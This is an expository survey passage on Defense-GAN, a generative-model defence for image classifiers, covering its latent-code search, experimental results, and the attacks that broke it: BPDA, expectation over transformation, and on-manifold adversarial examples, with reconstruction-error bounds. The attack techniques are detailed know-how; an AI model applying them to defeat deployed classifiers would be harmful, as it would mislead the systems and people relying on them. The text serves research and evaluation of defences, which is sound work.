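MagNet's autoencoder repairs an image in a single pass, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through the classifier. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced that pass with a search for the latent code z whose generated image G(z) is closest to the input.

The search comes from compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has values. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) assumed that the unknown signal was close to an output the generator could produce, and used gradient descent to find the code whose output best matched the measurements. Defense-GAN treats the altered image as the measurements and the attacker's perturbation as measurement noise.

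### The algorithm

The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images, without using their labels. In this type of GAN, the discriminator D gives each image a score instead of a probability, and the two networks compete over the difference between the average scores of real and generated images:

min over G of max over D of ( average of D(x) over real images − average of D(G(z)) over random codes )

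Samangouei and colleagues chose it because it trains more stably than the original GAN. Once training ends, the generator's parameters stay fixed. For each input x, the defence then takes four steps:

1. Draw R latent codes at random.
2. From each code, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance to the input: zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − α∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖₂², where α is the step size.
3. Keep the final code z* that gives the smallest distance.
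4. Classify G(z*).

The main experiments used L = 200 and R = 10.

The search needs several starts because the distance can have many local minima, where any small change to z worsens the match even though a better one exists elsewhere. Suppose the code is a single number and the generator makes two-pixel images, G(z) = (z, z²). For the input (0.5, 2), the squared distance has a minimum of 0.74 at z = 1.30 and another of 3.18 at z = −1.13. A search that takes small steps from any point below −0.17 ends at the worse minimum. If starting codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 43% fall below −0.17, but the chance that ten independent starts all do is only about 0.02%. Real generators are harder to search. According to *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), finding a good match typically takes hundreds or thousands of steps and several restarts.

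### Why clean images should survive

Samangouei and colleagues argued that clean images should come back almost unchanged. They relied on a theorem that the same three researchers had proved in another paper. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that under ideal conditions

average over clean x of ( min over z of ‖Gₜ(z) − x‖₂ ) → 0

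where Gₜ is the generator after t training steps. Their argument is that the distribution of generated images converges to the distribution of clean ones. The generator then covers nearly every image that has a real chance of occurring, so some code reproduces it.

The theorem requires both networks to have enough capacity to represent the data. The discriminator must also reach its optimum at every update, each generator update must improve on the last, and the clean images must come from a continuous distribution over a bounded region. Kabkab and colleagues acknowledged that these conditions may be too strict in practice, since training the discriminator to its optimum each time may not be feasible.

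The proof also assumes that clean and generated images have a probability density over the whole pixel space. If the generator's code has fewer dimensions than the image, its outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in that space and have no such density. Under the manifold hypothesis, natural images have none either. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply in the setting that motivates the defence.

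Even where the theorem holds, it concerns the best possible code, which gradient descent may not find. Bora and colleagues kept these issues apart. For random linear measurements, they proved that with high probability

reconstruction error ≤ 6 × (distance from the true signal to the range) + 3 × (size of the noise) + 2 × (shortfall of the search)

The constants do not carry over directly to Defense-GAN, but the same three things can go wrong. The generator may be unable to produce the clean image, the perturbation may change which output is closest, and the search may stop at a poor match. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) proves that a gradient method can find the best code for generators with random weights, but it leaves open which model of the weights would be realistic for trained generators.

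None of this shows that the search removes a perturbation. Samangouei and colleagues hypothesised that it does, reasoning that adversarial noise follows a different distribution from the training images.

The Defense-GAN experiments can be used to check the claim that clean images are reconstructed almost exactly. If they were, a classifier trained on original images should classify the reconstructions as accurately as one trained on reconstructions. On reconstructions of clean MNIST images, with L = 200 and R = 10, the classifier trained on originals was 97.1% accurate and the one trained on reconstructions was 98.6% accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing in ten classes, the figures were 83.7% and 91.5%. The clothing reconstructions evidently differed from the originals in ways that reduced the first classifier's accuracy.

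The generator can also produce images unlike anything in the training data. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) found in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* that many of Defense-GAN's reconstructions of adversarial examples were ambiguous and belonged to no class. They attributed this to "holes" in the latent space, which are codes from which the generator makes unnatural images. Bora and colleagues had added a penalty proportional to ‖z‖² to keep their search near typical codes, but Defense-GAN minimises only the distance. Chen and colleagues tried a different penalty for the same purpose, but unnatural images still appeared.

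### Why the search hinders gradient attacks

An attacker can easily compute gradients through the generator and the classifier, because together they form one ordinary network. The difficulty is that the input x affects the answer only through the search. Writing E for the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖₂², the attacker has to track how each step of the search responds to x:

∂zₜ₊₁/∂x = (I − α ∂²E/∂z²) · ∂zₜ/∂x − α ∂²E/∂z∂x

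Here I is the identity matrix. The attacker must apply this rule L times, using large matrices of second derivatives at every step. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this requires a prohibitive amount of computation when L is large, and they considered the search the most important difference between Defense-GAN and MagNet.

Chen and colleagues agreed that unrolling the whole search is impractical even at about 50 steps, and added that the gradient would probably vanish. An early step influences the final code only through the bracketed factor of every later step. If each factor shrinks that influence by 5%, less than 0.004% remains after 200 steps. Picking the best of R results creates another obstacle, since a tiny change to x can change which start gives the best result.

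The search makes the exact gradient expensive, but later attackers found cheaper substitutes for it.

### Attacks by someone who knows the classifier

Samangouei and colleagues ran their white-box tests on four classifiers, labelled A to D, using all 10,000 test images from each data set. They used three attacks: FGSM with ε = 0.3, a version of FGSM that starts with a small random step, and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack. The classifiers used with Defense-GAN had been trained on reconstructions. The table gives percentage accuracy for classifier A. In the last row, the figures for the three defences are as reprinted in *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018).

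| Data set and attack | No attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 99.7 | 21.7 | 98.8 | 19.1 | 65.1 |
| MNIST, randomised FGSM | 99.7 | 17.9 | 98.8 | 17.1 | 77.4 |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 99.7 | 14.1 | 98.9 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 93.4 | 10.2 | 87.9 | 8.9 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, randomised FGSM | 93.4 | 10.2 | 88.8 | 9.6 | 44.7 |
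| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 93.4 | 7.6 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 15.7 |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN appeared to restore almost all the accuracy lost to the attacks. The other classifiers gave similar results, with the lowest accuracy, 91.6%, for classifier B under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The two defences compared with Defense-GAN were weak baselines. The adversarial training used only FGSM examples, which gives little protection against stronger attacks. Meng and Chen had never claimed that MagNet could resist a white-box attacker, and the version tested here differed from theirs. Samangouei and colleagues mention no detectors and describe a reformer with up to 256 filters per layer, whereas Meng and Chen used three in most layers.

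The Carlini-Wagner attack was also weaker than usual. It ran for only 100 steps, with the constant c fixed at 100 instead of tuned by binary search. Even the undefended MNIST classifier kept 14.1% accuracy under this attack. Samangouei and colleagues did not test PGD.

It is doubtful whether any of these attacks worked effectively through the search. Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including the random starting codes, but found that knowing the codes made little difference. Two of them later co-wrote a follow-up, *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), which states that earlier tests of Defense-GAN and PixelDefend had either left out attacks on the complete system or failed to make them succeed, because the gradient was hard to compute. The high scores are therefore better evidence that Defense-GAN removes perturbations aimed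 at an undefended classifier than that it withstands an adaptive attack.

Samangouei and colleagues took the rise in accuracy with L, the number of search steps, as evidence that the search itself protected the classifier. Under white-box FGSM on MNIST, classifier A was 94.7% accurate at L = 25 and 98.8% at L = 200. But short searches also produce poor reconstructions. In another of their experiments, a 25-step search reduced an MNIST classifier's accuracy to 92.7% with no attack. Better reconstruction could therefore explain the improvement even if longer searches were no harder to attack.

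### Attacks through a substitute model

Samangouei and colleagues' black-box results on Fashion-MNIST do not fit their description of Defense-GAN as consistently effective, which *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* repeats.

In this test, the attacker could see only the labels that the target classifier gave to chosen images. The attacker started with 150 test images, added synthetic ones, had the target label them and trained a substitute classifier on those labels. The attacker then ran FGSM with ε = 0.3 on the substitute to create adversarial examples. On MNIST, Defense-GAN was between 88.4% and 93.6% accurate across eight pairs of target and substitute. On Fashion-MNIST, the range was 37.2% to 58.6%. The best of these results was for target A with substitute B, where accuracy was 93.5% on clean images, 51.3% under attack with no defence and 58.6% with Defense-GAN.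 Adversarial training did better than Defense-GAN in six of the eight pairs.

Samangouei and colleagues blamed the large perturbation, which made the clothing hard to recognise even for people. A similar test gave 88.4% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 51.3% at ε = 0.3. But in the white-box test, classifier A was still 87.9% accurate against FGSM at ε = 0.3. An attacker with full knowledge can always run the black-box attack too, so a well-designed white-box attack must do at least as much damage. The gap of 29 percentage points is a sign that the white-box attack was far from the strongest available.

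The perturbed images still contained the information needed to recognise the clothing. Li and Ji reached an average accuracy of 76.8% in the same black-box setting, compared with 49.1% for Defense-GAN. Their autoencoder had an advantage because it was trained to clean up FGSM images with similar perturbation budgets, while Defense-GAN was trained only on clean images.

### Choosing the number of steps and starts

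Samangouei and colleagues varied L and R in black-box tests on MNIST, again with FGSM at ε = 0.3. The table shows percentage accuracy for a classifier trained on reconstructions.

| Steps L | Starts R | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7 | 79.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3 | 89.5 |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6 | 90.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4 | 53.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 95.2 | 82.0 |
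| 100 | 20 | 99.7 | 94.6 |

With only one start, the defence mislabelled nearly 30% of clean digits, presumably because many searches got stuck at a bad match. Both columns improve steadily as R rises.

More steps always helped on clean images, but accuracy under attack peaked at about 400 steps and then declined. The search minimises the distance to the altered image x + δ, not to the clean image x. Large features such as the strokes of a digit account for most of that distance at first, so the early steps tend to fit those. Later steps fit what remains, including any part of δ that the generator can reproduce. On a clean image, the remaining detail is part of the original, so fitting it helps. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from 55.2% at 800 steps to 53.4% at 1,600, a drop within the reported uncertainty.

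Stopping early therefore works as a filter, but the best stopping point depends on a perturbation the defender has not seen. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that L and R are critical and may be hard to tune without knowledge of the attack. Their released code also has a setting for the step size α. Their other main concern was that GANs are difficult to train, and a poor one reduces accuracy on both clean and altered images.

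### Reconstruction error as a detector

Defense-GAN can also reject inputs. Samangouei and colleagues proposed flagging an image as an attack if

‖G(z*) − x‖₂² > θ

The threshold θ is equivalent to a bound of η = √θ on the reconstruction distance. The method works like MagNet's first kind of detector, with the generator in place of the autoencoder. Detection worked well against FGSM with a large ε when L and R were also large. It was much less reliable with too few starts, because a failed search gives a clean image a large error too.

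The test became unreliable for small perturbations. If the generator reproduces none of the perturbation, FGSM with ε = 0.3 adds roughly 0.09 to the average squared error per pixel, while ε = 0.1 adds only 0.01. The smaller increase can be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in how well the generator reproduces clean images. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.03 on clean images, with a spread of 0.02. A change of 8 on the 0–255 scale adds less than 0.005, whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1.

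Lin and colleagues tried a different score, which compares the classifier's internal features for the input and its reconstruction. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Defense-GAN under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUC was 0.97 on MNIST, 0.78 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.68 on CIFAR-10. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, with the budget of 8, it was 0.65.

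### Harder images and running cost

Samangouei and colleagues also tested Defense-GAN on gender classification using CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Accuracy with the defence was above 90% under both versions of FGSM, but between 74.7% and 82.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without the defence, accuracy on clean images was about 95%.

On CIFAR-10, the main problem was poor reconstruction. Lin and colleagues found that Defense-GAN reduced accuracy on clean images from 95% to 44%. Accuracy was still 43% under FGSM and 44% under Carlini-Wagner when the attacks targeted the classifier without the defence. Li and Ji ran the original code against black-box FGSM with ε = 0.3 and measured 20.2% accuracy for one classifier and 11.7% for another, where random guessing would give 10%.

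A closer match does not necessarily fix this. Lin and colleagues compared direct search with a trained encoder that predicts the latent code in one pass. On CIFAR-10, direct search had the lower average squared error (0.03 versus 0.10), but a classifier recognised only 44% of its reconstructions, compared with 59% of the encoder's. Squared distance counts every pixel equally, including pixels that carry little information about the class.

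The search is also slow. With L = 200 and R = 10, each input needs 2,000 forward passes through the generator and 2,000 backward passes, whereas MagNet's reformer needs a single forward pass. On one graphics processor, Samangouei and colleagues measured about 0.68 seconds per image with ten starts and 0.54 seconds with one, a small difference because the starts can run in parallel. They considered these times acceptable for most applications. Li and Ji needed 442 seconds for 1,000 images, and doubling either L or R doubled the time. Extra starts probably added so much time because a large batch leaves no spare capacity to run them in parallel. At 0.44 seconds per input, checking the roughly 100,000 heartbeats in a day-long ECG one by one would take about 12 hours.

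Li and Ji's alternative, Defense-VAE, took nine seconds for the same 1,000 images. It trains a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new images, to turn altered images into clean ones. Defense-VAE is fast, but its training requires examples of attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier A's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 87.0% when training had included that attack and 43.5% when it had not. Adding examples from DeepFool, an attack that makes similar perturbations, raised the lower figure to 85.1%.

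Lin and colleagues kept the search but used their encoder to choose a single starting code. They trained the encoder on the generator's outputs, so they needed neither attack examples nor the original training data. The encoder removed the need for random restarts and raised Defense-GAN's accuracy on clean images from 81% to 88% on Fashion-MNIST and from 44% to 66% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result was still far below the undefended classifier's 95%.

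## How Defense-GAN was defeated

Defense-GAN scored well in white-box tests because attackers could not get a useful gradient through its search, but adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues named this problem obfuscated gradients and developed tools to get around it. Their 2018 attack on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded, and another team broke the defence completely in 2019.

### Obfuscated gradients

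Defences can make gradients useless to an attacker in several ways. Some include a step, such as rounding, that has no gradient or a misleading one, and Athalye and colleagues call these gradients shattered. Others make random choices each time they run, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. A third group, which includes Defense-GAN's search, runs a network many times in a row, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through the steps.

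Test results often reveal the problem. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, and an attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attacker with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. If the results break these rules, the attack has probably missed adversarial examples.

Samangouei and colleagues' MNIST results for Defense-GAN break all of these rules. As on Fashion-MNIST, black-box FGSM reduced accuracy more than white-box FGSM. The Carlini-Wagner attack takes many steps and has no limit on the perturbation, yet it left classifier A almost 99% accurate and did no better than single-step FGSM.

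According to *AutoAdvExBench*, masked or obfuscated gradients are the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. In its tests of AI agents from early 2025, the best agent made only 22 of 51 published defences differentiable and never found a fix when the resulting gradient pointed in a useless direction.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans the input and f classifies the result. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) takes advantage of the fact that g should change a clean image very little, so g(x) ≈ x. A function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, and the attacker pretends that g does too:

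∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the real defence on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned one.

Suppose g rounds a number to the nearest tenth, f(u) = u², and the attacker wants to increase the output. At x = 0.34, g returns 0.3 and the output is 0.09. The true gradient is zero, because a tiny change to x does not change the rounded value. BPDA uses the slope of f at 0.3, which is 0.6. A step of 0.1 times that slope moves x to 0.40, and the output rises to 0.16.

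The attacker has to keep the real defence, g, in the forward pass. Replacing g in both passes would amount to attacking the undefended classifier, so the attacker would not learn which changes the defence removes. Because the gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

The replacement for g can be any differentiable function that behaves similarly. For example, thermometer encoding, another 2018 defence, turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros by comparing it with a series of thresholds. Athalye and colleagues used a smoother version of these comparisons only in the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, the developers' own attack had left accuracy at 50%, but BPDA reduced it to 0%.

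### Expectation over transformation

For random defences, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. If t is a random transformation that the defence applies to the input, then

∇ₓ ( average over t of f(t(x)) ) = average over t of ∇ₓ f(t(x))

so the attacker can draw several random transformations at each step, compute the gradient for each and follow the average. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in half of all runs and −1 in the other half. The true average is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel. A single run gives the wrong direction half the time, but the average of ten runs does so only about 5% of the time.

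In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed EOT to fool classifiers with physical objects. They designed a pattern for a 3D-printed turtle by averaging over simulated viewpoints, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. In 100 photographs of the printed turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice. The simulation approximated real conditions closely enough for the attack to work. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

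EOT works the same way when the defender supplies the randomness. One 2018 defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%.

An attacker can combine the two tools against a defence that is both random and hard to differentiate. This combination is still a standard test. *TARO* (2026), a diffusion-based defence, was tested with 50 steps of BPDA, with gradients averaged over 15 runs. *PurSAMERE* (2026) fixed the random seed and gave it to the attacker, which made averaging unnecessary. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of BPDA, which treats g as leaving its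 input unchanged, as ineffective against diffusion models.

### PixelDefend

PixelDefend shows how BPDA can defeat a defence that uses a generative model. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, repaired images with a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from those before it. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

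PixelDefend goes through the image in order and sets each colour value to the most probable one within a fixed distance of the original. This approximates a search for the most probable image within that L∞ distance of the input, which would take too much computation. On CIFAR-10, Song and colleagues let each value change by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. They chose this limit to be larger than the attack they expected, but small enough to preserve accuracy on clean images.

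With an attack budget of 8, the strongest attack tested reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 92% to 0%. PixelDefend raised accuracy under attack to 46%, but reduced accuracy on clean images to 85%. Adding adversarial training with FGSM examples and adjusting the repair distance to each input raised accuracy under attack to 70%. However, these attacks targeted the classifier without PixelDefend in front of it.

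Song and colleagues also tried to attack the complete system by unrolling the repair into one very deep network. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. It took about ten hours to process 100 images. They argued that few perturbations would fool both the PixelCNN and the classifier, because the two were trained separately, but they invited others to try.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid backpropagating through PixelDefend's deep network. They ran PixelDefend normally in the forward pass and ignored it in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9% at the same budget of 8. They used a newer version of PixelCNN because a trained copy was available, so the two figures are not from exactly the same system. The approximation g(x) ≈ x suits PixelDefend well because the repair can change each value by at most 16. Training the two models separately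 did not help much because the attacker sees the repaired image at every step and can keep adjusting the input until the change survives.

Athalye and colleagues also rejected the idea that a defence is more secure because attacking it takes longer. If two defences are equally robust, the one that takes ten times as long to attack is no more secure. This objection applies to Samangouei and colleagues' argument that calculating gradients through Defense-GAN's search would take too much computation.

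### Adversarial examples in the generator's range

Athalye and colleagues first considered an ideal version of Defense-GAN, with a search that always finds the closest image the generator can produce. If the input is already an image that the generator can produce, this search returns it unchanged. The attacker can therefore skip the search and look for an adversarial example among the generator's own outputs:

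min over z of ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original x, and ℓ falls as the classifier's output moves towards a wrong answer. The attacker needs only the gradients through the generator and the classifier, and these are easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues call this change of variable reparameterisation.

The attack started from the code whose output best matched the original image and ran 50,000 steps of gradient descent, which took less than a minute per image. It succeeded on every MNIST image. The mean L2 distortion was about 2.1, 46% higher than the 1.45 for the undefended classifier. Part of that increase probably comes from the generator, which cannot reproduce most original images exactly, so even its best match differs from the original before the attack changes it to fool the classifier.

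An attacker can choose an adversarial image inside the generator's range that still looks like the original digit. Such on-manifold adversarial examples undermine the reasoning behind Defense-GAN, because Samangouei and colleagues had expected adversarial images to lie further from that range than clean ones.

### Why the real search was harder to fool

The attack failed against the actual defence. Defense-GAN searches from random codes for a limited number of steps, so it usually returns a slightly different image even when the input is G(z). Adversarial examples made with no safety margin tend to lie just past the boundary between two classes, and this small change can push them back across it. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) saw the same effect in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They found generated images of faces that fooled a gender classifier, but none fooled it after the search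 had reconstructed them.

Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real search with BPDA, as they had done with PixelDefend, and added a penalty for large L2 perturbations. This reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. They report the attack's success rate as 45% in the main text and 50% in the appendix, but give the same accuracy in both.

They did not explain in detail why BPDA worked less well here. One likely reason is that g(x) ≈ x is a poorer approximation for Defense-GAN than for PixelDefend. PixelDefend can only adjust each pixel slightly, whereas Defense-GAN generates a new image with no limit on how far it may be from the input.

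A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy under attack, and the real one did better only because its search was imperfect. In a 2018 conference talk, Carlini described completely defeating Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

### Adding noise to the latent-code search

Jalal and colleagues met this challenge by returning to the generator's range and treating the search's mistakes as random noise. Their attack is a one-sided version of a search over pairs of latent codes that they also used to train classifiers. For an original image x with true class y, the attacker looks for the latent code that solves

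max over z of ( average over τ of h( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ) ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here h is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of y, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. The vector τ contains a random number for each of the 784 pixels. Dividing τ by its length and multiplying by σ gives noise with an L2 norm of σ. At each step, the attack adds 100 samples of this noise to the generated image and uses the combined gradient, so the attack is a form of EOT.

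To enforce the distance limit, the attack adds a penalty term, λ · (0.0051 − ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784). It adjusts z to increase the total and λ to reduce it. If the image is too far from the original, the bracket is negative, so λ grows and the penalty increases until the image moves back within the limit. The attack starts at the code that best matches x, runs several times and keeps the most successful result.

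The noise forces the attacker to find an image well beyond the boundary between the right and the wrong class. Suppose an adversarial example lies 0.1 beyond this boundary, and the search shifts it by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 along the line that crosses the boundary. The search returns it to the correct side 40% of the time. If the example lies 0.5 beyond the boundary, no shift of this size can return it. Averaging over noise of length σ favours such examples, because most of the surrounding images must be misclassified too.

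The attacker doesn't have to compute a gradient through the search, or even predict its result. The added noise only roughly models the search's errors, which move the result from one generated image to another instead of changing pixels independently. A rough model was enough, as it was with the printed turtle. The adversarial example is also an image the generator can produce, so Defense-GAN's detector, which looks for large reconstruction errors, would be unlikely to catch it.

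Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of the defence. The first used the settings from Athalye and colleagues' attack, with 20,000 search steps and 20 random starts. With σ = 0.5, accuracy fell to 3% on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The second used the original settings of 200 steps and ten starts. With this shorter search, repeated runs on the same image could give very different reconstructions, so they tried six values of σ for each image, from 1 to 3.5. This reduced accuracy to 5%.

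The defender cannot easily stop the attack by changing the length of the search. A longer search makes smaller errors, so it behaves more like a perfect search, which adversarial examples in the generator's range already defeat. Shortening the search increases the errors and forces the attacker to add more noise, but it also makes reconstructions of clean images less accurate.

### The size of the perturbations

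The budget of 0.0051 looks tiny because it is the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the ordinary L2 norm is 0.0051 × 784, or about 4.0. With that much, an attacker could change every pixel by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, or turn 16 pixels from black to white. The table compares this budget with other perturbations of MNIST images.

| Perturbation | L2 norm |
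|---|---|
| Mean needed to fool the undefended classifier | 1.45 |
| Budgets Jalal and colleagues used to test adversarially trained classifiers | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Mean for adversarial examples in the generator's range | 2.1 |
| Budget for the attacks that left 55%, 5% and 3% accuracy | 4.0 |
| Most that FGSM with ε = 0.3 can produce | 8.4 |

A budget of 4.0 is large for MNIST, so the attacks that used it do not show that invisible changes defeat Defense-GAN. It allows sixteen black pixels to turn white, which may be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9. Such a change is more likely when the attacker searches among generated images, because these can alter the shape of a digit instead of adding scattered noise. Some of the successful examples may therefore no longer clearly show the original digit, which would make them invalid as adversarial examples.

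The 3% figure is also not comparable with adversarial training results at smaller budgets. Under PGD with 40 steps, a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method was 89.9% accurate at a budget of 1.5 and 76.1% accurate at 2.5. Jalal and colleagues did not report Defense-GAN's accuracy at either budget.

The original claims fail despite the large budget, because Samangouei and colleagues made them for FGSM with ε = 0.3, which allows an L2 norm more than twice as large, and for a Carlini-Wagner attack with no distortion limit. The drop from 55% to 3% also came from a better attack, not a larger budget. Athalye and colleagues describe 0.0051 as the maximum distortion among their successful attacks, while Jalal and colleagues describe it as the average but used it as the maximum for their own attack. Under either description, the later attack was allowed no more distortion than the earlier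 one.

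## What a bound on reconstruction error guarantees

Defense-GAN can reject an input that is too far from anything its generator produces. A reconstruction bound of this kind limits where an attacker can put an altered image and, by the triangle inequality, how far apart two reconstructions can be. It does not guarantee that the classifier will give both reconstructions the same label.

Jalal and colleagues worked this out for a simple defence called Invert-and-Classify, which they introduced only as a step towards an attack and did not recommend using. It is essentially Defense-GAN with its detector turned on. It searches for the latent code z that best reproduces the input x, rejects x if the reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x‖₂ reaches the bound η, and otherwise gives G(z) to the classifier f.

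### How far apart two reconstructions can be

Suppose x is a clean input, x′ is an altered version within ε of it, and the defence accepts both. Let G(z) and G(z′) be their reconstructions. The direct distance between the reconstructions cannot exceed the length of a detour through x and x′:

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖G(z) − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − G(z′)‖ < η + ε + η = 2η + ε

With η = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the reconstructions are less than 1.3 apart. This holds even if gradient descent misses the closest generated image, because the defence checks the distance that the search reached and rejects the input if that distance is too large.

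Without rejection, the argument needs two more assumptions: the clean input lies within η of the generator's range, and the search always finds the closest generated image. G(z) is then within η of x, and so within η + ε of x′. The closest generated image to x′ cannot be further away than that, which gives

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ η + ε + (η + ε) = 2η + 2ε

or 1.6 in the example. If the search for x′ stops at an image that is s further away than the closest one, the limit grows by s. Samangouei and colleagues ran their main classification tests of Defense-GAN without rejection and with an inexact search, so neither limit applies to those results.

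A defence can also build the limit into its search for a repaired input. *PurSAMERE* searches only within a fixed L2 distance of the original, so the first derivation applies with that distance in place of η, and the defence doesn't need to reject any inputs. The paper also proves that, under local assumptions about the generative model, the repaired input approaches a local peak in the probability of the data as the search noise shrinks, although the classifier could still be wrong at that peak.

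The same gap exists in Invert-and-Classify. The defence labels every accepted x′ correctly if f labels G(z) correctly and gives the same label to every generated image within 2η + ε of it. The derivation does not show that f has this property. The distance is also larger than the attacker's budget, more than four times as large in the example. However, f has to be reliable only on images that the generator can produce.

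Lowering η shortens the distance but makes the defence reject more clean inputs, unless the generator also improves. Even with a perfect generator and η close to zero, the classifier f must withstand changes of size ε on the generator's range if the defence rejects inputs, and changes of size 2ε if it only projects them onto that range.

### What projection and rejection can gain

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved the case of η = 0 in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. For each clean input, they compared the distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier labels differently with the distance to the nearest input of any kind that it labels differently. Adding an exact projection in front of the classifier makes the second distance at least half of the first.

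They estimated both distances for several undefended classifiers, using generated images. The table gives the 25th percentile of each distance as a percentage of the typical length (norm) of an image. The last column gives half the first distance, which is the minimum the theorem guarantees after exact projection. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data set and classifier | Nearest generated image | Nearest input of any kind | Guaranteed after projection |
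|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small network | 3.3 | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

Exact projection onto the range would increase the distance to the nearest error by a factor of about 15 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but would barely increase it for ResNet-101 on SVHN. Projection helps most when a classifier is much weaker off the range than on it. Even with exact projection the distances are small, and the true distances may be smaller still, because an attack can overestimate them.

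The gain from rejection has a similar limit. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any system that can reject inputs and is robust at budget ε implies a classifier without rejection that is equally robust at ε/2. The new classifier keeps the system's label for every accepted input. For a rejected input, it searches for an accepted input within ε/2 and uses that input's label. If the rejected input is within ε/2 of a clean input, the search succeeds because the clean input itself qualifies. Any input it finds is within ε of the clean input, so the original system labels it correctly.

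For neural networks, this search is usually too hard to carry out, so the theorem isn't a practical defence. Tramèr instead used the theorem to check published claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 4, but the best known classifier without extra training data reached only about 79%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the state of the art.

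### Flat surfaces and separate points

Suppose a recording of one heartbeat has 187 samples, and the model of clean data is a 10-dimensional subspace, so that every clean heartbeat is a weighted sum of ten basic shapes. Projecting a recording onto this subspace removes the part of a perturbation at right angles to it. A perturbation in a random direction spreads its squared length evenly over the 187 dimensions on average, so projection keeps about 10/187 of the squared length, or √(10/187) ≈ 23% of the length. If the perturbation has length ε = 0.3, about 0.07 remains. But if an attacker builds the perturbation from the same ten shapes, projection leaves the full 0.3.

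Projection onto a flat subspace never moves two inputs further apart, so the reconstructions in this example are at most 0.3 apart, however large the reconstruction errors are. How much this protects a classifier depends on which directions the classifier uses. If its score is a weighted sum w·x, a perturbation of L2 norm ε can change the score by up to ε‖w‖ without the defence and up to ε‖Pw‖ with it, where Pw is the part of w inside the subspace. If Pw is 23% as long as w, the attacker needs a perturbation about 4.3 times as large for the same effect. If w lies inside the subspace, projection offers no protection.

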